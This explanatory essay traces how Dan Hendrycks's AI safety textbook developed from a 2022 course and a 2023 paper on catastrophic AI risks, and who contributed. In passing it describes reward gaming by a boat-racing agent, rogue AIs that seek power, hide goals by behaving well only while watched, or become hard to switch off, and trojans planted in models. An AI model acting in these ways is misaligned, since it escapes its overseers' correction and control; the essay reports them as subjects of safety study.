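# How Dan Hendrycks's textbook "Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society" was written and published

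## The book and the machine learning course that came before it

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how engineers, companies and governments might manage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the US nonprofit that produced the book, and holds a doctorate in machine learning from the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrycks's earlier work includes GELU, a mathematical function inside GPT and many other neural networks, and MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The textbook went online free in 2024, and CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, then published it in print.

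In the introduction, Hendrycks says he wants to pull together scattered knowledge about AI risk, make its core ideas more precise and lower the barrier for newcomers. The publisher aims the book at upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates, but readers need no background in AI or philosophy and can follow the main points without the few formulas. Hendrycks thinks most people reason about AI risk with models they have never spelled out. He wants to replace these with explicit models that have a long record in engineering, economics, biology and other fields.

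The eight chapters fall into three parts. The first, AI and Societal-Scale Risks, contains an informal survey of catastrophic risks, which grew out of a 2023 paper, and a primer on how current AI systems work. The second, Safety, starts with the faults of a single AI system, then covers safety engineering, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, and complex systems, whose behavior can't simply be inferred from their components. The third, Ethics and Society, is by far the longest, at about 210 of some 490 pages. It covers which values to give AI systems, why companies and states so often fail to cooperate, and how to govern the technology.

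In the introduction, Hendrycks limits the book to large and sometimes irreversible threats from more advanced systems. He leaves most present-day harms to other authors, listing malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, weaker social connection and environmental damage as subjects they already cover well. Chapter 6 is a partial exception, with about eleven pages on bias and fairness.

### The 2022 course

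CAIS had already released a free course for a much narrower audience. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (August 2022), by Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang (posting as TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z), presented lectures on machine learning (ML) safety that Hendrycks had worked on for eight months. They wanted to offer the course because newcomers to AI safety often received little more than a list of posts and papers. They considered Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals* the best conceptual overview, but nobody offered a course on the experimental side of the field, or one with lectures, readings and assignments that a university could adopt unchanged. Perhaps most important to them, the existing material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI might threaten human existence, and machine learning researchers could not be expected to start out with that openness.

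The course's seven sections were Background, Hazard Analysis, Robustness, Monitoring, Alignment, Systemic Safety, and a closing discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Five sections had written questions, and four of those also had programming exercises. For example, students implemented defenses against attacks on models and tried to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and triggers later. TW123 and colleagues called the course a beta version, and two lectures did not exist yet. Hendrycks thanked Zhang, Woodside, Rui Wang, Jason Ding, Steven Basart, Nathaniel Li and Joshua Clymer for help with the design.

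The new course already had its first students in ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week CAIS summer program mostly for undergraduates. The program taught general machine learning and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) before spending weeks six to eight on the course. Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. He said that Hendrycks had not made the course for the program and that CAIS would have released the lectures anyway. The deep learning weeks were so hard that students gave the safety material about two weeks of work instead of the intended three. Of the graduates, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The sample favors the program because only graduates answered,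 and they had to answer to collect the last of their stipend.

CAIS then ran the course by itself as an eight-week online program, first from September to November 2022. The call for the next round, *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety course*, gave dates of February 20 to April 21, 2023, and a workload of five hours a week. It listed deep learning, multivariate calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics as prerequisites. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* lists another round from June 12 to August 14, apparently also in 2023. If that year is right, the last known round ended less than a year before the textbook appeared.

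### Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

The middle four sections of the course take their names from an earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divided the technical work of making machine learning safe into four areas.

Robustness is the ability to withstand hazards, such as inputs altered by an attacker or events unlike any seen before. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden but ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means identifying hazards, and includes tools that flag unusual inputs, models that accurately estimate their own uncertainty, and searches for hidden functions. Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going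 the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. This was possible because the score was only a proxy for winning the race, a problem they call proxy gaming. Systemic safety applies machine learning to the surroundings in which AI systems operate, for example by finding flaws in the software around them or improving the forecasts political leaders rely on in a crisis.

All four areas are needed because a system with well-chosen goals can still fail in a situation nobody foresaw, or run on software that a criminal has hacked. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the areas as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, that together stop more problems than any single slice could.

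TW123 and colleagues credit two other works as the basis of the course's closing section. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) drew on ideas from safety engineering and argued that safety researchers should pay attention to the balance between safety and general capabilities, since work that makes a model safer may also make it more powerful. Hendrycks and Woodside's "Pragmatic AI Safety" posts (2022) discussed similar ideas for forum readers.

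### The course and the book compared

The textbook's introduction and acknowledgments do not name the course, Introduction to ML Safety, as a source, and neither does the Center for AI Safety's launch post, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The claim that the book grew out of the course is therefore an inference from the large overlap between them.

| Section of the 2022 course | Where the matter stands in the book |
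|---|---|
| Background (deep learning review) | Chapter 2, now a primer for beginners |
| Hazard Analysis (risk decomposition, accident models, black swans) | Chapter 4, with complex systems in chapter 5 |
| Robustness | Section 3.3 |
| Monitoring | Section 3.2 |
| Alignment (honesty, power-seeking, machine ethics) | Section 3.4; machine ethics in chapter 6 |
| Systemic Safety (decision-making, cyberdefense, cooperative AI) | Section 3.5; cooperation in chapter 7 |
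| Existential risk (hazards, safety and capabilities, coevolution of humans and AI) | Chapter 1, section 3.6 and section 7.5 |

Some of the overlap could come straight from the older papers, but other parts point more specifically to the course. An early 2023 version of the course timetable, *Schedule*, renames the Hazard Analysis section "Safety Engineering", which is also the title of the book's chapter 4. The accident models in that section include the bow tie, a diagram with barriers against an accident on one side and barriers against its consequences on the other. Chapter 4 also includes the bow tie, but the 2021 paper does not. The moral parliament, too, is in the course and the book but not in the 2021 paper. It is a procedure in which an AI system that does not know which moral theory is right simulates delegates for each theory, lets them bargain and vote, and acts on the result.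 The course covered it in the lecture on machine ethics. Hendrycks gives it two subsections of chapter 6 and uses it again in chapter 4 as an example of redundancy.

Chapter 4 of the printed book also contains a small slip. It refers the reader back to a "Single Agent Control chapter", but no chapter has that name. It also lists robustness, monitoring and control, while chapter 3 has a section headed "Alignment". CAIS renamed the alignment section of its course at some point, and an undated, apparently later syllabus in its *Introduction to ML Safety* calls that section "Control". Chapter 4 most likely keeps some wording from the period when the course used the newer term.

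The four areas overlap. Proxy gaming falls under alignment in the 2021 paper, under monitoring in the 2022 lectures and under robustness in the book. Each choice is defensible, since a better goal, closer monitoring and a more robust measure of success would all help. The meaning of systemic safety also changed. In 2021 it meant research that uses machine learning to protect the setting in which AI operates, whereas Hendrycks's examples in chapter 4 of the book are better information security, less inequality and better mental health, none of which requires machine learning.

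Unlike the course, the book has no programming exercises and does not require a background in deep learning. The course had a lecture on calibration, which taught students to check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but the book has no separate section on it. In place of coding exercises, the book's website has videos, slides, quizzes and discussion questions. CAIS also built a separate online course around the text for people without technical training.

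The material new to the book is mostly social science. Chapter 6 has sections on law, markets and the measurement of wellbeing, and chapter 8, on the governance of AI by companies, states and international bodies, has no counterpart among the lectures. The book also expands the course's treatment of game theory. *Schedule* lists Nash equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing course alone) and the stag hunt, a standard puzzle about trust, under the single lecture on cooperative AI, while the book's section on game theory runs to about 34 pages. Evolution was expanded too. The August 2022 announcement included a planned lecture on the coevolution of humans and AI, the timetable of early 2023 had one on natural selection among AI systems, and chapter 7 of the book ends with a full section on evolutionary pressures.

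The lectures' influence is clearest in Chapters 3 and 4, which take up about 120 pages, or a quarter of the book. So the course can explain the structure of the technical core and some topics elsewhere, but hardly the whole book.

### The disaster risk equation

A similar account of risk appears at every stage. In a footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues describe risk as the prevalence of a hazard, times people's exposure to it, times the harm it does, and they illustrate this with a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor corresponds to systemic safety, warning signs that reduce exposure correspond to monitoring, and young adults, who break fewer bones than the elderly, correspond to robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika write the relation as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and caution that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The course taught this version, again with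 a slippery floor. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, by an oil and gas engineer who took the course, gives the pairings taught to students, in which alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces the exposure and robustness reduces the vulnerability.

In the book, section 4.1.4 introduces the "disaster risk equation" and the formula itself stands at the end of section 4.1.5:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

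The sum runs over every hazardous event h. P(h) is the probability that the hazard leads to an accident, given that someone is exposed to it. Severity is how harmful the accident is in itself, so a fall is more severe on a marble floor than on carpet. Exposure is how many people cross the floor and how long it stays wet, and vulnerability is how easily those people are harmed. Hendrycks split the course's "hazard" term into probability and severity, and added the sum.

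Suppose, using invented figures, that one crossing in a thousand ends in a fall, a typical fall costs $2,000, people cross the floor 500 times a day, and vulnerability is 1 for an average adult. The risk is 0.001 × 2,000 × 500 × 1, or $1,000 a day. Signs that cut the crossings to 100 lower the risk to $200 a day. In a nursing home with 500 crossings and a vulnerability of 3, the risk is $3,000 a day. If a loose cable in the first hallway, without signs, adds a separate risk of $500 a day, the total there is $1,500.

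Hendrycks does not claim this kind of precision. He uses the equation to show that lowering any factor lowers the risk, and that bringing one to zero removes it. In the book's AI example, proxy gaming, developers can reduce exposure by catching the behavior early, the hazard by limiting the system's power, and vulnerability by giving the system a more accurate goal or depending on it less.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the formula by dividing its result by people's ability to cope afterwards, and the book does the same. Nobody recovers from extinction, so the divisor falls to zero and the risk becomes infinite, which both texts accept. But the formula then gives the same result for a one-in-ten chance of extinction as for a one-in-a-billion chance, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. It also cannot express the goal that Hendrycks suggests a page or so earlier, of keeping the chance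 of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

The "nines of reliability" work better for that purpose. If p is the probability that a system does not fail, the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Hendrycks's goal amounts to four nines per century. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely and, if failure would end civilization, makes civilization's expected lifespan ten times longer. In the 2022 paper, this argument comes directly after the risk equation and is followed by safe design principles, then systemic factors such as safety culture. Chapter 4 follows the same order, with a discussion of accident models before the systemic factors. The book has eight design principles, six of which are among the paper's seven.

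### A participant's objection

The engineer who wrote the summary liked the use of safety engineering but was unhappy with the lectures on existential risk. These lectures repeated hazards from earlier in the course and quoted famous people's opinions, but the engineer wanted a thorough argument for how unsafe machine learning could end in catastrophe. The engineer found weaponized AI the most concrete case, and had more trouble seeing how deceptive or persuasive AI would lead to catastrophe or how the course's techniques would prevent it. Woodside replied that the section was unfinished. Another reader defended the light treatment, arguing that some students came only for the technical content and that heavy emphasis on extinction might drive them away.

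The book does much better on the first complaint. Hendrycks puts the catastrophic scenarios at the front and says in the introduction that they should give readers "a concrete picture" of the risks. Chapter 1 has separate sections on bioterrorism, persuasive AI, power-seeking and deception, although the one on persuasive AI is only about a page long. Chapter 3 adds passages on "tail risks", the unlikely but extreme forms that each technical problem might take, including an AI system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The book addresses the second complaint less fully. The proxy gaming example connects a named danger to particular countermeasures but doesn't estimate how much any of them would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

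## How the 2023 paper became the first chapter

The catastrophic scenarios at the front of the book come from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They posted the first version on June 21, 2023 and the sixth on October 9. The papers behind the 2022 course had addressed machine learning researchers, but the three say in a footnote that they wrote this one for a wide audience.

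Hendrycks and his coauthors also published the paper in forms that more people might read. On June 22, 2023, *Catastrophic Risks from AI #1* began serializing it for forum readers. The post appeared under "Dan H", the name Hendrycks had used to announce the course, and also ran on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. *Catastrophic Risks from AI* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) collected the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika) condensed the paper for the CAIS website. When CAIS cross-posted that summary on LessWrong, it said it hoped to make the research more accessible and to share its policy recommendations in a more convenient format. Those recommendations are the main omission from the version in the book.

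### Four sources of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks by cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In malicious use, someone causes harm intentionally. In one of their examples, researchers took an AI system that designed drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The category also covers governments and companies that use AI to entrench their power.

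An AI race can push people toward a disaster that nobody wants. Suppose military leaders see a 10% chance that giving weapons more autonomy will let them escape control and wipe out humanity, but a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back. Hendrycks and his two coauthors think rational leaders might accept the 10% risk. The other side can reason the same way. If both go ahead and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²), and neither side gains much of an advantage. The three consider failing to stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and Hendrycks kept that judgment in the book.

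Organizational risks come from accidents. OpenAI researchers were once training a system to write helpful, uplifting text when they mistakenly flipped the sign of its reward while cleaning up code. Overnight, the system began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. Competition makes such accidents more likely, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they also happen without it, citing the Chernobyl disaster.

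Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against people's interests, and here the cause is internal to the system. They could arise through proxy gaming or through goal drift, which the three call the most speculative part of their account. An AI that keeps finding power useful for its tasks might come to want power for its own sake, much as people come to want money they have no plans to spend. An advanced AI might also hide the problem through deception, behaving well only while people are watching, like the Volkswagen engine software that lowered emissions only during laboratory tests.

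### What the chapter keeps

Most of chapter 1 is the paper with light copyediting. The opening, on how quickly technology has accelerated, is almost word for word the same. So are the story of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and the account of the cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks also kept all five of the paper's invented stories. In the one about bioterrorism, a startup's biology model leaks online and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions.

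One of the paper's typing errors remains in the printed textbook, where the boat-racing AI still "did not not circle the racetrack", although someone corrected others, such as a war becoming "more more likely". Both texts also quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying, in a video from September 2023, that "we should not resist succession" by AI. The paper first appeared three months before that video, so Hendrycks either started from a later version of the paper or updated the two texts together.

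The deliberate edits mostly soften the tone. The passage that quotes Sutton is about accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible and without restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues had called this view "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology leaders, but in the book Hendrycks calls it only "common". In Section 1.6, on how the risks interact, he still warns of a permanent totalitarian regime and of human dependence on an automated economy, but no longer describes them as existential risks. In the conclusion, he changes the claim that AI could surpass human intelligence in nearly all respects relatively soon to say that this is "plausible". He also adds that, besides research on controlling AI, societies need to coordinate so that progress does not outrun their ability to respond.

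The chapter summary on the book's website also softens the description of rogue AIs. The paper's abstract refers to agents "far more intelligent than humans", while on the website Hendrycks writes of systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks". The printed chapter's wording, "a technology that is more intelligent than we are", is closer to the paper's.

The chapter changes the paper's "deep learning" to "DL", which Hendrycks does not spell out until chapter 2, making the text harder for beginners. Presumably someone replaced the phrase throughout the manuscript without checking where it first appeared.

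### What Hendrycks cut

Hendrycks removed far more than he rewrote. He cut the executive summary, the appendix of twelve frequently asked questions, and the "Suggestions" and "Positive Vision" parts of each of the paper's four main sections. He also cut most of the pictures, going from eighteen numbered figures in the paper to two in the chapter, a graph of world production and a drawing of the Swiss cheese model.

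The chapter still refers to some of the missing parts. In section 1.2, Hendrycks still says he will conclude with strategies against malicious use, but the section ends with the bioterrorism story. In section 1.3, he promises "policy suggestions" but ends with a story about AI systems taking over the economy. In section 1.6, he changed "this paper" to "this chapter" in a sentence about the many interventions it outlines, although the chapter omits most of them.

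Anyone who reads only chapter 1 therefore learns a lot about the dangers but little about how to reduce them. Organizational risks are the exception, because the discussion of safety culture and layered defenses was outside the "Suggestions" and the book kept it. The conclusion gives each of the other risks little more than a sentence of advice. Cutting the suggestions was reasonable in a book with a long chapter on governance, but the "Positive Vision" parts were worth keeping because they described what success would look like. In the one for AI races, developers deploy a system only when its catastrophic risks are negligible, and spend years on testing and monitoring before they start on the next generation.

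In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues had answered objections that newcomers are likely to raise. One was that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. They replied that a catastrophe might unfold too quickly, that power grids might depend on the system by then, and that its users might resist. Another was that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. They pointed out that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it, a comparison that remains in the chapter's section on deception.

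The appendix also contained a stricter safety target than the book does. In it, the three gave "under 0.001% per century" as an example of a negligible existential risk. The goal in chapter 4 of the book allows ten times that risk.

### Where the proposals went

Many of the paper's suggestions have counterparts later in the book. The closest match is in biosecurity, where section 8.5.5 repeats three measures against pandemics: monitoring wastewater for pathogens, far-range ultraviolet light and better protective equipment. The other counterparts mainly share a subject with the paper's suggestions.

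| Suggestion in the 2023 paper | Corresponding part of the book |
|---|---|
| General defenses against pandemics | 8.5.5, Improving Resilience |
| Restricted access to dangerous systems | 8.3.1, Distribution of Access to AI |
| Legal liability for developers | 8.5.2, Liability for AI Harms |
| Safety regulation | 8.5.1, Standards and Regulations |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | 8.5.4, Public Ownership over AI |
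| Protection of models against theft | 8.5.7, Information Security |
| International coordination | 8.6, International Governance |
| Safe design principles | 4.3, Safe Design Principles |
| Detection of unusual behavior | 3.2.7, Evaluations and Anomaly Detection |
| Research on the inner workings of models | 3.2.3, Approaches to Transparency |
| AI for cyberdefense | 3.5, Systemic Safety |

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted companies to be legally liable for what their AI systems do. One example they gave was strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. Liability would give companies a reason to reduce risks and buy insurance, and the price of their services would better reflect the harm they cause. They also proposed that companies offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services and check who their customers are. Developers would have to show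 that a system poses minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it for anyone to download. The book discusses liability under national governance, and access to AI systems as part of a broader question about how widely to distribute powerful AI.

Liability, access controls and regulation are common proposals in AI governance, so their appearance in both works does not show that Hendrycks moved text from the paper to the textbook. The design principles are stronger evidence. Of the five listed in the paper, defense in depth, redundancy, separation of duties and fail-safe design have their own subsections in chapter 4. There is no subsection for loose coupling, which keeps a fault in one part of a system from spreading to the rest. Even this overlap could come from the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika rather than the 2023 paper.

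Some of the paper's bolder ideas have no heading of their own in the book. One was an international off-switch, which countries including the US, the UK and China would set up together so they could rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world. Another was that at least 30% of an AI lab's research scientists should work on safety.

Parts of the paper's appendix also have counterparts in the book. Hendrycks and colleagues responded there to the worry that slowing AI down would require global surveillance, arguing that governments could track the specialized chips used to develop AI, much as they track uranium. Section 8.7 of the book covers governing AI through computing power, which one heading describes as "physical, excludable, and quantifiable". The moral parliament also appears in the appendix, as a way for AI systems to respect people who disagree about ethics.

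### Four risks and eight chapters

The four categories also serve as a rough guide to the rest of the book. In the introduction, Hendrycks maps malicious use to chapter 8 (governance), AI races to chapter 7 (collective action problems), organizational risks to chapter 4 (safety engineering) and rogue AIs to chapter 3 (single-agent safety), so the later chapters take up the risks in reverse order. He calls the mapping loose and imperfect because many of the ideas apply to more than one kind of risk. At the end of chapter 1, he gives a slightly different version that adds complex systems to the treatment of organizational risks, and says that the choice of values for AI systems, the subject of chapter 6, can make many of the risks better or worse.

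The risks also overlap. In an example from section 1.6, a company under competitive pressure spends less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. That accident would belong in at least three chapters. The order in which the material was developed probably matters too, since the core of chapters 3 and 4 follows an outline that Hendrycks had used in the 2022 course, before the paper with its four categories existed. He therefore more likely used the categories to introduce those chapters than to plan them.

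Section 1.6 also fits awkwardly with the book's scope. In it, Hendrycks argues that ignoring the harms AI already does "normalizes them" and could let society drift into danger, yet his introduction leaves most of those harms to other authors. Those authors may well cover them better, but students whose course assigns only this book will see little of the connection between current harms and later danger that he considers important.

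### Natural selection among AI systems

According to both the paper and the book, Section 1.3.3, on evolutionary pressures, "draws heavily" on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which Hendrycks had written alone earlier in 2023.

The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three. Many developers build many different systems. The successful ones become the basis for the next generation, and rivals imitate them. Systems may spread faster if they automate more work or are harder to switch off. Since natural selection often rewards selfish behavior, he concludes that the most influential AI systems could end up selfish, especially if competition is intense and they adapt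 quickly.

The argument depends heavily on what Hendrycks means by "selfish". He applies the word to any trait that expands the influence of AI at humans' expense, so a system that puts people out of work counts even if it has no concept of humans. This makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because automating a job is much less dangerous than deceiving people or resisting shutdown. He comes closer to those dangers when he compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options and could outcompete the first. That is plausible, but only where breaking the law gives an advantage and the authorities are bad at detecting it.

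An obvious objection is that people choose which AI systems to build and could choose unselfish ones. Hendrycks replies that people have only "nominal influence", because companies that put safety ahead of competitiveness fall behind. He cites OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to focus more on safety but came to believe they had to sell products too. These examples are good evidence that competition changes companies, but weaker evidence that it has made AI systems more selfish.

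Governments can also change what competition rewards. In the "Suggestions" on AI races, Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed regulations that would give a competitive advantage only to companies with higher safety standards. If such rules worked, selection would favor safer systems. Cutting the suggestions therefore removed one of the best answers to the evolutionary argument from the chapter that introduces it.

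Hendrycks returns to the theme in section 7.5, which runs to about thirteen pages, compared with about four in chapter 1. Its main subsections cover generalized Darwinism, which extends evolutionary ideas beyond biology, and the levels at which selection can act.

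## Who wrote the book

Dan Hendrycks is the only author listed on the book's title page, in its Library of Congress data, and on the copy on the preprint server arXiv. He is also the sole copyright holder. Chapter 1, however, began as a paper by three people. Hendrycks acknowledges the other people who worked on the book at the very end, on pages 495 and 496, where he thanks 27 for "major contributions" to particular chapters and appendices and ten more for managing, editing or commenting.

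Hendrycks explains that writing the book alone would have taken him several years ("many years" in the website's *Acknowledgements*), and that the delay would have made it much less valuable because people urgently need to understand the risks. This is a good reason to get help, but it doesn't explain why none of the helpers became coauthors.

### The credits by chapter

| Part of the book | People credited with major contributions |
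|---|---|
| 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | Mantas Mazeika, Thomas Woodside |
| 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | Adam Elwood, Jeremy Hadfield, Corin Katzke, Anna Swanson |
| 3. Single-Agent Safety | Spencer Becker-Kahn, Joshua Clymer, Abra Ganz, Jeremy Hadfield, Jesse Hoogland, Adam Khoja, Aidan O'Gara, Thomas Woodside |
| 4. Safety Engineering | Laura Hiscott, Suryansh Mehta |
| 5. Complex Systems | Max Heitmann, Laura Hiscott |
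| 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | Jeremy Hadfield, Suryansh Mehta, Shankara Srikantan, Toby Tremlett, Aron Vallinder |
| 7. Collective Action Problems | Ivo Andrews, Sasha Cadariu, David Lambert, Avital Morris |
| 8. Governance | Mauricio Baker, Matthew Barnett, Lennart Heim, Laura Hiscott, Suryansh Mehta, Jonas Schuett, Shankara Srikantan, Robert Trager, Thomas Woodside |
| Appendix: Normative Ethics | Suryansh Mehta, Toby Tremlett |
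| Appendix: Utility Functions | Suryansh Mehta, Shankara Srikantan |

Longer chapters did not necessarily have more contributors. The governance chapter has nine contributors for about 49 pages, while the longest chapter, on collective action problems, has four for about 84. It is the only chapter in the table that shares no contributors with another.

Twenty-one of the 27 people have one credit each. Mehta has five, for three chapters and both appendices. Woodside, Hadfield, Hiscott and Srikantan have three each, and Tremlett has two. The names above are in alphabetical order. Hendrycks usually lists them in a different order, which may reflect how much each person did, but he doesn't say so.

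The printed book has no appendices, so its last two credits are for material available only online. The website has seven appendices, and Hendrycks doesn't separately credit anyone for the other five, which include ones on reinforcement learning and evolutionary game theory. Perhaps he cut some of these from the chapters, in which case the chapter credits would cover them.

### Specialists and generalists

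The match between people and subjects is clearest in Chapter 8, on governance. Jonas Schuett studies risk management inside AI companies, Robert Trager studies international governance, and Lennart Heim studies the computing power that AI development requires. The chapter has a section on each of these subjects, and its reading list includes a 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues on the international governance of civilian AI. Hendrycks credits people only with the chapter as a whole, so the match doesn't establish who wrote each section.

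Five of the nine contributors to the governance chapter, Schuett, Trager, Heim, Barnett and Baker, worked on no other chapter. The other four, Woodside, Mehta, Hiscott and Srikantan, are also credited elsewhere in the book. Outside experts may have supplied much of the chapter's substance, with a smaller group who knew the rest of the book fitting it in.

Mehta was probably central to that group, as one of the book's two editors and its most frequent contributor. Mehta has an Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics and an Oxford master's in economics, and has done research at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to *Suryansh Mehta*, a staff biography from Longview, the grantmaking organization where Mehta now works. This background suits the governance chapter, both appendices, and chapter 6, which covers moral philosophy and economics.

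It is a less obvious preparation for Chapter 4, on safety engineering, where the only other person credited is Laura Hiscott. She studied physics at Imperial College London, trained in science communication at the European Southern Observatory and has worked in press offices and at magazines, according to her AI Frontiers biography, *Laura Hiscott*. Neither biography mentions safety engineering. The 2022 course and Hendrycks's paper with Mazeika already contained an outline of the chapter, so perhaps it mainly needed people who could explain difficult ideas to beginners. Hiscott still writes with Hendrycks, and both are named on the November 2026 issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

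Two of the eight contributors to chapter 3, Joshua Clymer and Thomas Woodside, had also worked on the 2022 course. Hendrycks thanked both for help with its design, and Woodside managed the summer program where it was first taught. This overlap is only modest evidence that the book grew out of the course, because people at one organization often work on several of its projects. The other five people Hendrycks thanked for help with the course do not appear in the book's acknowledgments.

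Chapter 1 also cites Woodside's own work, a paper on AI-driven persuasion written with Matthew Burtell. There is only slight evidence of what several other contributors might have brought to the book. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, the announcement of a hackathon for physicists, later listed Jesse Hoogland as a speaker from the research group Timaeus. A user called "aogara", presumably Aidan O'Gara, helped post early issues of CAIS's newsletter, which the Effective Altruism Forum collects as *AI Safety Newsletter*.

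### Managers, editors and reviewers

Jay Kim and William Hodgkins managed the project, and Rebecca Rothwell edited the book alongside Mehta. Corin Katzke, who had contributed to the chapter on AI fundamentals, was the course manager. On the book's website, Hendrycks is again the only person named as developer of the course.

Some inconsistencies remained after editing. In the introduction, which Hendrycks signed, "summarises" and "familiarise" have British spellings, while "analyze" and "prioritize" have American ones. This mix is consistent with several people having worked on the text, but it doesn't show who wrote which sentence. The governance reading list also contains a raw citation label, "ho2023international", two items below the paper it appears to refer to.

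Hendrycks thanks eight people by name for feedback: Mazeika again, Paul Salmon, Matthew Lutz, Bryan Daniels, Martin Stoffel, Charlotte Siegmann, Lena Trabucco and Casey Mahoney. He does not give their fields or say which chapters they read. He also thanks the 2023 CAIS philosophy fellows and the participants in "our AI Safety Sprint Course", without naming individuals.

### The philosophy fellows

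The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) reported that a dozen academic philosophers had spent seven months on its philosophy fellowship and produced 21 research papers. The fellowship was open to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts the fellows posted for comment. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists a grant of $1,433,000, which also paid for a workshop and competition prizes. The grant's stated purposes did not include helping with a textbook.

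Still, the fellows were well suited to the job. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* that it had recruited philosophers because it thought AI safety research suffered from unclear concepts. One of Hendrycks's goals for the book was to make the field's core ideas more precise. The fellows' papers also covered some of the book's topics. J. Dmitri Gallow wrote about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue similar means, such as gaining power. Chapter 3 has a section on whether seeking power as a means can be rational. William D'Alessandro asked whether an AI that followed strict moral rules would be safe, a question close to the subject of chapter 6.

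At least two fellows, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, had published an argument more hopeful than most of the book's first chapter. Their paper, "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe", appeared in a journal in August 2023. Hendrycks thanks the fellows only as a group, so there is no way to tell whether either of them commented on the draft, or whether any objection changed the text.

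Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, was editing a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* with Hendrycks, and some of the fellows wrote a survey of AI deception with CAIS staff. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist and guest speaker at the fellowship, later endorsed the book as "a must-read". Such ties are normal in a small field, but they mean that much of the feedback Hendrycks mentions came from people who already had some connection with his organization and may have been less likely to question the book's basic approach.

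### The Sprint Course

The "AI Safety Sprint Course" is harder to identify because Hendrycks doesn't say what it taught or when it ran, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did not mention it in its review of 2023. CAIS reported two online rounds of the older machine learning course that year, with about 100 participants in total, and invited readers to express interest in a new course based on the textbook.

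That new course is one candidate for the "sprint". When the Center for AI Safety launched the textbook online, it announced nine weeks of small-group discussions followed by a four-week personal project, to run from July to October 2024. But thirteen weeks is long for a sprint. The sprint's participants also gave feedback while Hendrycks was writing and revising the book, and the cataloging data in the printed edition is dated September 28, 2024, so people on the summer course could have caught late mistakes but could hardly have influenced the structure.

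A short trial of the material before the public launch seems more likely. It would have been useful because the book is for people with no background in AI, and it would have been hard for CAIS's researchers or a group of professional philosophers to judge whether a beginner could follow it.

### One author, many contributors

Hendrycks says he had support with research, writing and editing, but he does not say who did which, so "major contributions" could mean any of these. Someone in the table might have drafted thirty pages, or supplied notes that he then rewrote.

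Chapter 1 is a partial exception because its source is public. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, has nearly the same text and lists three authors, though it does not show who wrote each paragraph either. Only one of the three is credited as an author of the book. The other two are listed as contributors at the back.

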